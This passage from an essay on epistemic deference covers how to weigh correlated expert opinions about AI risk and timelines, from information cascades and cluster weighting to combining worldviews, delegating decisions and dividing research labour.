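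A model whose errors differ from those of other models can be valuable even if it isn't the most accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in the best group, because its forecasts were the least like the others'.

None of these models had access to the others' answers, so errors can be highly correlated even without discussion. Their developers trained them on much of the same text in similar ways. People who read the same books and papers may also make correlated errors.

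### Where AI researchers get their estimates

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke argued that few of the people who quote a date for advanced AI have worked one out themselves. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's dates as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Someone who hears the same date from 30 friends will then be too sure of it. One reader described asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain ability soon. The prediction had reached them through a chain of smart people from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so his opinion was worth a lot in this case, but the people who repeated it added little to it.

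Clarke gave no count of the sources, but invited readers to take a survey. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, named the people they deferred to most on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least roughly twice as often as anyone ranked below the four of them.

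Cotra had written a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The survey only partly supports Clarke's suspicion. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody asked how much weight they gave each person they named. Many said they relied on their own view, but one later admitted that this view had come partly from spending time around a group and picking up its beliefs. Some of the people who were named less often may also have been deferring to those named more often.

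Chains of deference can be long. Cotra has since said that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they have more practical experience with leading AI systems. Greenblatt, in turn, adjusts his own timelines for other experts' views. So someone who adopts Cotra's current estimate may be three steps away from the evidence.

If 50 people rely on Cotra's report, none of its evidence is lost, and the researcher only has to avoid counting it 50 times. Recruitment can hide some evidence, because people who found the arguments weak mostly went to work on something else, and a survey of the field won't include what they noticed.

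Social pressure also hides evidence, since people with private doubts may keep quiet. An anonymous survey can reveal those doubts, but not the ones people never formed because they had stopped looking for reasons to doubt. Pressure can also come from dislike of outsiders. Another reader of Clarke's post suggested that when an unpopular critic argues that advanced AI is far off, people in AI safety may react by expecting it even sooner.

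Errors that come from shared training are harder to correct, because asking a field's members for their private views won't reveal a flaw that all of them have overlooked. Only someone with different training is likely to notice it.

When people learn from each other's estimates, their errors become more correlated, but each person can also become more accurate. Suppose two colleagues with independent errors share their estimates and both adopt the average. Their errors are now identical, so they count as one expert in the formula, but one who is as accurate as their two original estimates combined. No information is lost as long as other people count them once. But the group will have less evidence if people who expect to adopt its view stop gathering their own.

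### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers disagree about whether the second of two dependent opinions adds anything. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already taken account of the guru's opinion learns nothing more from his followers' opinions, however many followers he has.

Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Once you know that the guru believes a claim, learning that a follower agrees multiplies your odds by this ratio:

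chance the follower agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the follower agrees if it is false

A follower's agreement with a guru adds evidence that the guru is right only if the follower would have agreed less often had the guru been wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the guru is right stay the same. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who copies the guru 80% of the time but is no more likely to do so when the guru is right.

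A logic exam in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows how much a partly dependent opinion can add. Beth gives the right answer five times in six. If the question is yes or no and you have no other information, the odds are 5 to 1 that her answer is right. If Chad copies her, the odds are still 5 to 1. If he instead checks her work, always accepts a correct answer, and catches half of her mistakes, his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. If he had worked separately and been as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised them to 25 to 1.

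Chad's agreement is therefore useful evidence even though he started from Beth's answer. Agreement from a researcher who read Cotra's report looking for mistakes is similarly useful. But a second reader's approval adds no evidence if that reader would miss the same mistakes as the first.

Barnett quotes Elga, who calls it "completely uncontroversial" that outside opinions should move us only to the extent that they're independent. Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about much else, agrees with him here: "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

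Jennifer Lackey argues that dependent opinions from peers still add evidence. If Chad checked Beth's answer, his agreement is evidence that it is right. If he only checked that she was good at logic, his decision to copy her is evidence that she is. And if he copied her without thinking, Lackey says, he was behaving irrationally and wasn't Beth's peer.

Barnett accepts much of this but thinks Lackey has misidentified the evidence in the second case. If Chad had decided Beth was reliable and then missed the exam, you would have just as much reason to trust her. His judgment that she is reliable is evidence, and his copied answer adds nothing to it. Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the agreement with certainty. If you could, the second opinion adds no evidence once you know the first.

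By this test, people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how they walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, it's equally likely to be either. The millions were bound to agree with each other, so their judgments count as one judgment. Similarly, when a thousand people independently apply the same argument about AI, they test whether they can apply it correctly, not whether its premises are true.

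In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is most doubtful when you know little about the guru, because the kind of followers he attracts may then be evidence of how good he is. If several careful people who could have chosen anyone chose to defer to Cotra, that is some reason to trust her, though a much weaker one if they chose her because everyone else had.

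Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, an outsider who knew how each group forms its beliefs shouldn't side with the creationists.

### How a crowd gets stuck on a wrong answer

A group can ignore most of its own evidence even if every member reasons well. Suppose people decide one after another whether an argument for AI catastrophe is sound. At first, they all think it equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person hears the earlier verdicts, forms a private impression that is right two times in three, and announces only a verdict. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own impression.

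1. The first person has nothing else to go on and announces her own impression.
2. The second person does the same. If his impression matches her verdict, he agrees with her. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced, so he follows his own impression.
3. If the first two disagree, their impressions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.
4. If they agree, the third person has two impressions on one side and at most one on the other, so she agrees with them whatever she thinks herself. Nobody can learn her impression from her verdict. The fourth person therefore has the same information about the others as she had, and he agrees too, as does everyone after him.

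Economists call this an information cascade. If each person's own impression is right two times in three, the first two people are both right 4 times in 9, both wrong once in 9, and split 4 times in 9. Everyone else follows the first two if they agree, and the process starts again if they split. The group is therefore four times as likely to settle on the right answer as the wrong one, so it ends up wrong one time in five, however many people join. If 51 people had each voted on their own impression, the majority would have been wrong less than 1% of the time.

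The people in the cascade are being reasonable. They can work out that only two impressions lie behind the consensus, and so correctly put its chance of being right at 80%. Someone who arrives later and counts 50 verdicts as 50 separate impressions makes a serious mistake.

This cascade depends on people announcing verdicts instead of probabilities. After two verdicts of "sound", a third person with the same impression would say 89%, and one with the opposite impression would say 67%. A fourth person could tell from the number which impression the third had, so that evidence wouldn't be lost. People who report a probability of AI catastrophe therefore reveal more of their evidence than people who only say that they're worried. In practice, it's harder to recover someone's evidence from a number, because listeners don't know what probability that person started with or whom they had already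 listened to.

Cascades also developed consistently in a laboratory experiment that Anderson and Holt published in 1997, which a commenter on Clarke's post quotes. Some groups settled on a wrong answer after misleading early signals and kept it even when later signals were better.

Other experiments have let people revise numerical estimates after seeing each other's. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions over several rounds. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't improve. In 2017, Becker and colleagues found that when everyone had equal influence and saw only a few other people's answers, the group's average became more accurate, because people with worse initial answers tended to move further. When one central person had much more influence, the group moved towards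 that person's answer, whether or not it was better.

The deference survey suggests that people forecasting AI timelines were closer to the second arrangement, with Cotra near the centre. But the experiments were short and used questions whose answers could be looked up. Researchers who argue for years can exchange reasons as well as numbers, and a central figure may have become central by having better reasons.

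### Counting heads or counting clusters

Collecting people's views before they talk to each other prevents a cascade, because it records every impression. It also keeps one person from dominating the discussion. But most AI researchers heard other people's estimates long ago, so the impressions they now report as independent may already reflect those estimates. Collecting separate answers also doesn't remove errors that come from shared training, as the language models show.

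The researcher can also ask people where their estimates came from, as Clarke recommends. If someone says she defers to Cotra, the researcher can easily adjust for it. Others may not know, because, as one commenter on Clarke's post points out, people can believe technical arguments persuaded them when they are really deferring to whoever made the arguments. Those arguments also usually reach them through people who liked them, while the counterarguments do not.

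Once a researcher knows who relied on whom, she can weight clusters of people instead of individuals. Suppose 50 people in one community say 20% and five outsiders say 1%. The average probability is 18% if each person gets equal weight, and 10.5% if the community and the outsiders get equal weight as two groups. Averaging log odds instead gives 16% and 5%, so the choice between weighting individuals and weighting clusters matters with either formula.

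Weighting the two clusters equally may be too crude, since 50 people probably provide somewhat more evidence than five. She could instead weight each cluster by its effective number of experts, but she would then have to guess the correlation within each cluster and still decide where one cluster ends and another begins.

| Weighting | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | 18% |
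| One vote each for the community and the outsiders | 10.5% |
| Effective numbers, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group | 12% |
| Effective numbers, with a correlation of 0.3 in the community and independent outsiders | 8% |
| The community counts as four clusters and the outsiders as one | 16% |
| The community counts as one cluster and the outsiders as three | 6% |

A researcher could plausibly defend any of these weightings. The community may contain engineers, academics, forecasters and policy researchers who reason differently. The outsiders may include an economist, a historian and a biologist, or they may all rely on the same argument, that species rarely die out. A researcher who already favours a high or low probability can easily find a grouping that supports it.

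The organisers of the 2022 survey had the same difficulty. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one cluster, and gave Kokotajlo a cluster to himself. But Kokotajlo has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the inputs he thought were wrong, and getting a median of about 2030, which was very different from hers. Another commenter has argued that his later models don't build on hers at all. Whether Cotra and Kokotajlo count as one source or two depends on whether the researcher is more worried about the model's structure or its inputs.

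She shouldn't group people just because they agree. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six will agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never influenced each other. If she treated everyone who said 20% as one source, she would throw away evidence whenever several people had separately got the answer right.

Sharing a developer can also be a poor guide to which models make the same errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues predicted that models from the same family would share more errors, but this held on only one dataset, and on the main one they shared slightly fewer. Hossain's team also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation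 can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. So grouping researchers by employer, or relying on one average correlation for the whole field, may not help much in deciding what their agreement is worth.

With language models, people can check a grouping against questions with known answers, but the researcher can't do that for AI catastrophe. She can group experts by the arguments and reports they relied on before she looks at their estimates, so that her preferred answer doesn't determine the grouping.

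## Should a deferential probability guide a choice?

Grouping experts differently can change the researcher's pooled estimate severalfold, but this matters only if it changes what she does. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of value, and a safety project that costs 1 unit would remove 5% of that expected loss. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the project is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × p, or 50p, so she should pay for it if p is above 2%. More generally:

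threshold = cost ÷ (share of the loss removed × size of the loss)

Averaging the two groups' probabilities in the 2023 project gave about 10%, while averaging their log odds gave 1.7%. The safety project is worth 5 units at 10% but only 0.85 at 1.7%, so whether it is worth its cost depends on which average she uses. If the project cost only 0.25 units, the threshold would be 0.5%, and it would be worthwhile under either average. If it cost 10 units, the threshold would be 20%, and she could reject it without choosing between the averages.

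The two possible mistakes also differ in size. Refusing would forgo a net gain of 4 units if 10% is right, while paying would lose her only 0.15 if 1.7% is right. So if one of the two figures is right, she should pay unless she is more than 96% sure that it's 1.7%. A defender of log odds could object that weighing the figures this way just averages probabilities.

When she can choose how much to spend, there is no threshold, and almost any change in her credence changes how much she should spend. Suppose that spending x units removes 5% × √x of the loss, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The best amount is then 625p² units, which is 6.25 units at a credence of 10% and 0.18 units at 1.7%.

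### Averaging chances and payoffs separately

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that people should very rarely base decisions on all-things-considered credences. He thinks you're more likely to be wrong when you go against a consensus, but being right is also more valuable. Suppose you think a novel plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did. Experts give it a 10% chance and think it would earn only $100. If you trust yourself and the experts equally, the average chance is 50% and the average payoff is $550, so the plan seems to be worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 by your estimates and $10 by theirs, for an average of $455.

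The missing $180 is the covariance between the chances and the payoffs:

average of (chance × payoff) = average chance × average payoff + covariance

Your chance is 0.4 above average and your payoff is $450 above average, while the experts' are below average by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives $180 in both cases, so the covariance is $180.

Averaging probabilities and payoffs separately can also make a plan look too good. Richard Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. Under one worldview, she would very likely get in and very likely regret going. Under another, she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. The averages suggest a fairly good chance of a fairly good opportunity, although applying doesn't look worth much effort under either worldview.

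Estimates of AI risk could easily follow this pattern. Suppose a pessimist gives catastrophe a 90% probability and thinks a safety project would remove 0.1% of the expected loss. An optimist gives catastrophe a 0.2% probability and thinks the project would remove 40% of the expected loss. With 1,000 units at stake, the project is worth 0.9 units to the pessimist and 0.8 to the optimist. But averaging the probabilities and the shares of loss removed separately gives 45.1% and 20.05%, which make the project seem worth about 90 units.

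Philip Trammell replied to Ngo that chances and payoffs are often correlated even when nobody defers to anyone. If you find the corner of something sticking out of the ground, it could be a box of treasure, which you could probably dig up, or a huge boulder, which you probably couldn't. To decide whether to dig, you multiply the chance that it's treasure by the chance of digging it up if it is, and by the treasure's value. Both chances are ordinary all-things-considered probabilities.

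The same approach works for Ngo's plan if you average the probabilities of complete outcomes:

| Outcome | You | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $1,000 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Earn $100 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Earn nothing | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The plan is now worth $450 + $5, or $455. The overall chance of success is still 50%, so the mistake was in using $550 as the payoff, not in the deferential probability. If the plan succeeds, your view is nine times as likely to be right as the experts', so the expected payoff is then $910.

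Ngo's example is therefore a good objection to averaging chances and payoffs separately, but not to acting on deferential probabilities. He anticipates this reply and answers that people who defer usually average them separately. He may be right, since surveys of AI risk usually collect estimates of the probability of catastrophe but not views on what would reduce it.

The logarithmic pool does badly here. You rule out one successful outcome and the experts rule out the other, so the pool assigns zero probability to both and probability 1 to failure. If the plan cost $5 to try, you and the experts would all go ahead, but someone using this pool would refuse. As in Ord's gambles, averaging probabilities makes sense if one view is right and you don't know which.

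Unpopular plans also don't necessarily bring larger benefits when they work. Someone who replied to Ngo gave the example of a pilot considering a landing method that 99% of pilots think unreasonable. The benefit if the pilot is right may be tiny compared with the harm if the pilot is wrong, and the benefit doesn't grow tenfold if 99.9% of pilots object.

### Letting each worldview choose a policy

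Averaging expected values can be difficult even if you keep chances and payoffs together. Ngo points out that one worldview may favour technical research and another cultural change, which may be very hard to measure in the same unit. A worldview that gives weight to tiny chances of astronomical payoffs can dominate the average. If the worldviews also have different values, the scale of each one's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying one worldview's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change which options it favours, but gives it far more influence on the average. You could rescale the utilities so that each worldview's have the same spread, but the spread depends on how you divide up the options, such as whether you list a weekend in Paris as one option or several.

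Ngo therefore proposes combining policies instead of probabilities. You estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, work out what it recommends and which decisions matter most under it, and look for a compromise. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview's delegate gets votes in proportion to how much you trust that worldview. The delegates spread their votes over the possible policies, and a policy's chance of being chosen is proportional to its votes.

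Suppose the researcher gives equal weight to her own worldview and her colleague's when choosing a research topic and deciding whether to campaign for slower AI development. The worldviews favor different choices in both cases. Under hers, making the choice it favors is worth 9 points for the topic and 1 for the campaign, while under his the values are 1 and 9. If she tosses a coin for each decision, the expected score is 5 points under each worldview. If she follows her worldview on the topic and his on the campaign, the score is 9 under each. She can find this trade without knowing how his points compare with hers or calculating a joint probability of catastrophe.

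Compromise is harder when there are only two options and the choice matters a lot under both worldviews. Ngo thinks this is rare, because real decisions usually offer many options. But a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model may have little room for compromise. Splitting resources can also be wasteful. Suppose the researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, so that each unit she spends on safety is worth 5 however much she spends. If she gives half her budget to another worldview's projects, which are worth 1 per unit, her average return drops from 5 to 3. Splitting makes more sense if returns diminish or if she doesn't trust the 10%.

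Ngo developed part of the proposal during the 2022 dispute over how far to trust Eliezer Yudkowsky, and debated it with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Ngo argued that the exact weight you give Yudkowsky matters little, because bargaining would trade his worldview's influence over most decisions for influence over the few that are crucial under that worldview. Shah replied that money and time are useful under almost every worldview. Cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of your resources elsewhere, and bargaining doesn't create more of them. Shah seems right about budgets, although the exact weights matter less when the worldviews have different priorities.

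They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo imagined that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had correctly predicted that computing power would drive AI progress, but believed that nobody could affect the future. Kurzweil would have an excellent forecasting record but no useful advice, so Ngo would base the weights on how well someone's past advice would have worked. Shah answered that an indifferent delegate would not influence the result, so you could still base the weights on the accuracy of people's beliefs. Ngo objected that if this delegate came to prefer one policy even slightly, it would give that policy all its votes.

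Shah rated people's past advice 7 out of 10 for how well it predicts their future impact, but only 1 for how easy it is to evaluate. He gave their stated beliefs 3 for prediction and 5 for ease of evaluation. He would use both, along with other signs of good judgement. Ngo thinks calibration is an especially poor guide, because the best-calibrated people may be those who always defer and have few useful ideas of their own. But people who don't defer can also give bad advice, and it may take decades to find out whether advice about AI catastrophe was good.

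Ngo concedes that delegates would have to understand each other well to bargain well, and that the parliament is meant for cases where you can't combine the worldviews that thoroughly. Delegates might also make threats, but he expects people to manage with simple, good-faith compromises. Another critic thinks he should instead examine the worldviews themselves. If two rules of thumb have each worked in many situations but disagree about whether alignment is hard, at least one must be wrong about alignment, and it is useful to find out which and why.

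A parliament seems most useful when the researcher can't work out what a worldview implies about the likely results of her choices. If she can, she uses more of what she knows by averaging over complete outcomes. Averaging also avoids a problem that arises when worldviews support the same policy for different reasons.

### Advisers who agree for opposite reasons

Suppose two advisers, Nina and Omar, are considering whether a government should fund a huge public AI laboratory. Nina wants faster AI progress and is 90% sure that the laboratory would speed it up. Omar wants slower progress and is 90% sure that the laboratory would slow it down by drawing researchers away from companies. Each scores the result they want at 1, the opposite result at −5, and no laboratory at 0. Each therefore expects the laboratory to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and votes for it.

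If you average their beliefs and their values, faster and slower progress each have a 50% chance and a score of −2. The laboratory is therefore worth −2, and the group should reject it. Rejecting it seems better, since one adviser would gain 1 and the other would lose 5 whether progress was faster or slower. I took the scores from a similar case in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is confident that he will win.

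The conflict is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any beliefs all its members share, and never chooses an option if another would be better by every member's own beliefs and values. They prove that under these assumptions the group must take its beliefs from a single member. In the laboratory example, the group would have to adopt Nina's values as well as her beliefs, because if it adopted her beliefs but still averaged the values, both possible results would score −2.

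Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes the same problem for an insurer who asks a panel of experts which policy to sell. The problem disappears if the experts all have the same probabilities or the same values. If the researcher's advisers share her values and disagree only about the facts, she can average their probabilities over complete outcomes, and the pooled expected value of each option will be the average of the advisers' expected values. So if all the advisers prefer one option to another, that option will also have the higher pooled expected value. Logarithmic pooling does not guarantee this, as the $5 plan showed.

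When values differ as well, some philosophers and economists would give up the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement like Nina and Omar's spurious. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope it will end their traditional way of life, while others expect it to bring a little convenience without changing that way of life. Mongin thinks this agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

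Gilboa and colleagues apply the unanimity requirement only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's probabilities and values must then both be weighted sums of its members'. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update by Bayes' rule. He finds that, under some minimal conditions, the group must combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically, as the logarithmic pool does. The right way to average probabilities therefore depends partly on whether the group will have to update on new evidence together.

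Even agreement about probabilities may not be enough. As with Ord's three cards, advisers who have seen different evidence can agree on a probability that their combined evidence contradicts. The researcher should therefore ask her advisers for their predictions, their values and the evidence they have seen, because if she asks only whether to go ahead, she can't tell whether a yes is spurious.

### Letting someone else decide

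Deference can also mean letting someone else make the choice. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would be at least as happy to use the expert's probabilities as your own. You would still apply your own values. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

Suppose you think an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. You expect an expert to give a 90% chance that it's safe if it is, and an 80% chance that it's unsafe if it isn't. You can bet $1 at even odds on which it is. If you choose, your expected gain is zero. If she chooses for you, you expect to win $1, because she will favour the right answer either way. If you instead expected her to give the wrong answer an 80% chance either way, you would expect to lose $1 by letting her choose.

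Dorst and colleagues prove that you are willing to let an expert make every decision for you if and only if you have what they call total trust in the expert. Total trust means that, for any quantity, such as the number of deaths from AI, if you learned only that the expert's estimate was at least some number, your own estimate would be at least that number too. They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if you always expect your own honest estimate to score better than any other number you could give. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result from single quantities to all of a person's opinions together.

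The account also works for experts who doubt themselves. An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt the expert's opinion if you learn exactly what it is. Suppose Bob is 80% sure that he is the expert. If you learned that he was, you would be certain that he was the expert, but Reflection would require you to be only 80% sure. Total trust avoids this contradiction because it doesn't require you to match the expert's opinion exactly. It doesn't settle how much experts should doubt themselves, and Dorst and colleagues note that it allows both the "right reasons" view and full conciliationism.

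Delegation gets riskier when the other person has different values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that delegating every decision requires almost perfect agreement about values, but show that delegating particular decisions can still be worthwhile. Suppose the researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and a colleague knows which. If she decides on the 1-unit safety project herself, she will approve it because the average risk is about 5%, which gives her an expected net gain of about 1.5 units. The colleague cares half as much about catastrophe, so his threshold for approving the project is 4% instead of 2%. He would still approve it at 10% and reject it at 0.1%, so letting him decide raises her expected gain to 2 units. If he cared so little that his threshold was 12%, he would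 never approve it, and she would do better to decide for herself.

Most experts deserve this kind of trust only on some questions. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. Before hearing her forecast, you give rain a 40% chance.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
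| 0% | 1 day in 5 | 0% |

Suppose a bet wins you $28 if it rains and loses you $72 if it doesn't, so it's worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72%. Without Alice's help, you would refuse the bet and gain nothing. If she decides for you, she takes the bet whenever she says 75% or 100%, and your expected gain is $1.20. But if you hear her forecast and decide yourself, you can allow for her slight overconfidence and bet only when she says 100%, which raises your expected gain to about $1.87. So even if you prefer Alice's judgement to your own, you can do better by combining them than by letting her decide.

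Dorst and colleagues suspect that trusting an expert on one question is always equivalent to delegating the decisions that depend only on that question, but they have not fully proved it. Few decisions about AI risk depend on a single question. Whether to fund a safety project depends on how likely catastrophe is and on how much the project would help, and the researcher may want to trust different people about each. Combining their answers can badly mislead her if they rest on different assumptions about the world. Suppose she took the pessimist's 90% probability of catastrophe and the optimist's estimate that the project would remove 40% of the loss. She would value the project at 360 units, although neither of them thinks it is worth even one. To avoid this, she should ask the optimist how much the project would help if the pessimist were right about the danger.

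## Does a research field do better when its members defer?

Suppose a researcher disagrees with most experts on 100 questions and is right about ten of them. If she can't tell which ten, she should side with the experts every time, because her credences will then be more accurate. But if everyone in the field does the same, nobody looks into the 100 questions and the experts' ten mistakes go uncorrected. Lewis, who argues for more deference than almost anyone, warns that a field in which everyone followed the consensus would stagnate.

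He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists because both are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. Their work can still be worthwhile. If a researcher spends a week checking each of 100 questions and finds 10 mistakes, and each correction saves the field a year, she spends 100 weeks and saves 520. She can do this while believing that the experts are probably right about each question.

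### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. So every chemist uses X-rays, and if only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it.

Kitcher supposes that each method has a maximum chance of success, p, which it approaches as more people work on it:

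chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

The larger k is, the sooner extra people stop making much difference. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. With N people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is then:

n = [kN + ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)] ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models.

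| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 66 | 34 | 73% |
| 55 | 45 | 74% |

The best split is 55 to 45. If each chemist cared only about winning a prize for the discovery, they would end up at 66 to 34. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize, so chemists leave the more crowded method until switching no longer improves their chances. In this example, chemists competing for a prize divide the work almost as well as a planner could.

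Dividing researchers between methods doesn't always help. With only ten chemists and the same figures, all ten should use X-rays, because they are too few to exhaust the better method. Some methods also achieve little until enough people work on them. Under another of Kitcher's formulas, a method might need all 100 chemists to reach its full chance of success, while 50 would reach only half of it. An even split would then lower the overall chance from 50% to 40%. A lone chemist may also have no reason to start on such a method, though Kitcher points out that a laboratory director could bring a whole team to it.

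The 45 model-builders can agree that X-rays are more promising and still build models, because so many colleagues are already using X-rays. Similarly, AI safety researchers could agree on which approach to alignment is most likely to work, and some could still pursue a different one. Deference harms this division of labour only if people copy each other's projects along with their credences. They may well do so. Lewis suspects that many people can't bear to spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong.

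### Keeping a disagreement alive

Kitcher's chemists already know how promising each method is, but researchers usually have to find out by trying, and they may give up on a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using clinicians who choose between two drugs. The old drug works half the time, and the new one works either slightly more or slightly less often.

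1. Each clinician starts with a random credence that the new drug is better, and prescribes whichever drug she favours.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates by Bayes' rule.
3. The clinicians repeat this until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

If they all go back to the old drug, they stop getting evidence about the new one and can't discover their mistake.

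In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. Such a drug will cure fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time, so misleading results are common. If every clinician sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can turn them all against the new drug at once. If they instead form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours, some are likely to keep using the drug and eventually persuade the rest. Clinicians in the ring took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better drug.

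Zollman found that strong initial opinions have a similar benefit, because stubborn clinicians keep testing the new drug. But clinicians who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field needs diverse opinions only for a while.

His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked for bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found none living in the stomach. On the usual account, researchers then abandoned for about 30 years the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, which turned out to be correct. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, re-examine whether Palmer's study was the main reason they abandoned it.

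The benefit of poor communication is fragile. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten clinicians who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 clinicians and a drug that worked 50.1% of the time, the ring always found the better drug, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

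Isolating researchers from one another helps only when a few of them are trying to tell apart two very similar options using little data. Research on AI catastrophe may be like that, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real fields match which model. They also think it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. A field could instead encourage some people to keep investigating the less popular option, or require more data before anyone rejects it.

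The clinicians in this model share their results and never defer to each other's opinions. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds a desire to conform and finds that it generally makes people less likely to choose the better option. Conformity mainly helps when people can't see each other's evidence and have to infer it from each other's choices. This suggests that AI researchers should defer less about published experiments, which they can read for themselves, than about a colleague's long experience with a particular AI model. People can also copy each other and still keep a variety of solutions. In simulations from *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

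Some evidence comes from real research too. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate when they came from centralised groups of scientists, whose experiments weren't independent. Such groups may also differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't prove that centralisation was the cause. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes an experiment in which 733 programmers competed to write an algorithm. Those who worked without communicating tried a much wider range of approaches.

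Appointing a devil's advocate may not be enough. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested temporary dissent in groups of AI models. It helped with one older model, GPT-4o mini. The results with another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggest that dissent helps only if the models revise their views and don't just produce more varied answers.

### When one mistake is enough

The case for deference is better when a single person's error can harm everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several people could take. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the step's value with some random error. If N people judge independently, and each has a chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful step is good, then:

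chance that someone takes it = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

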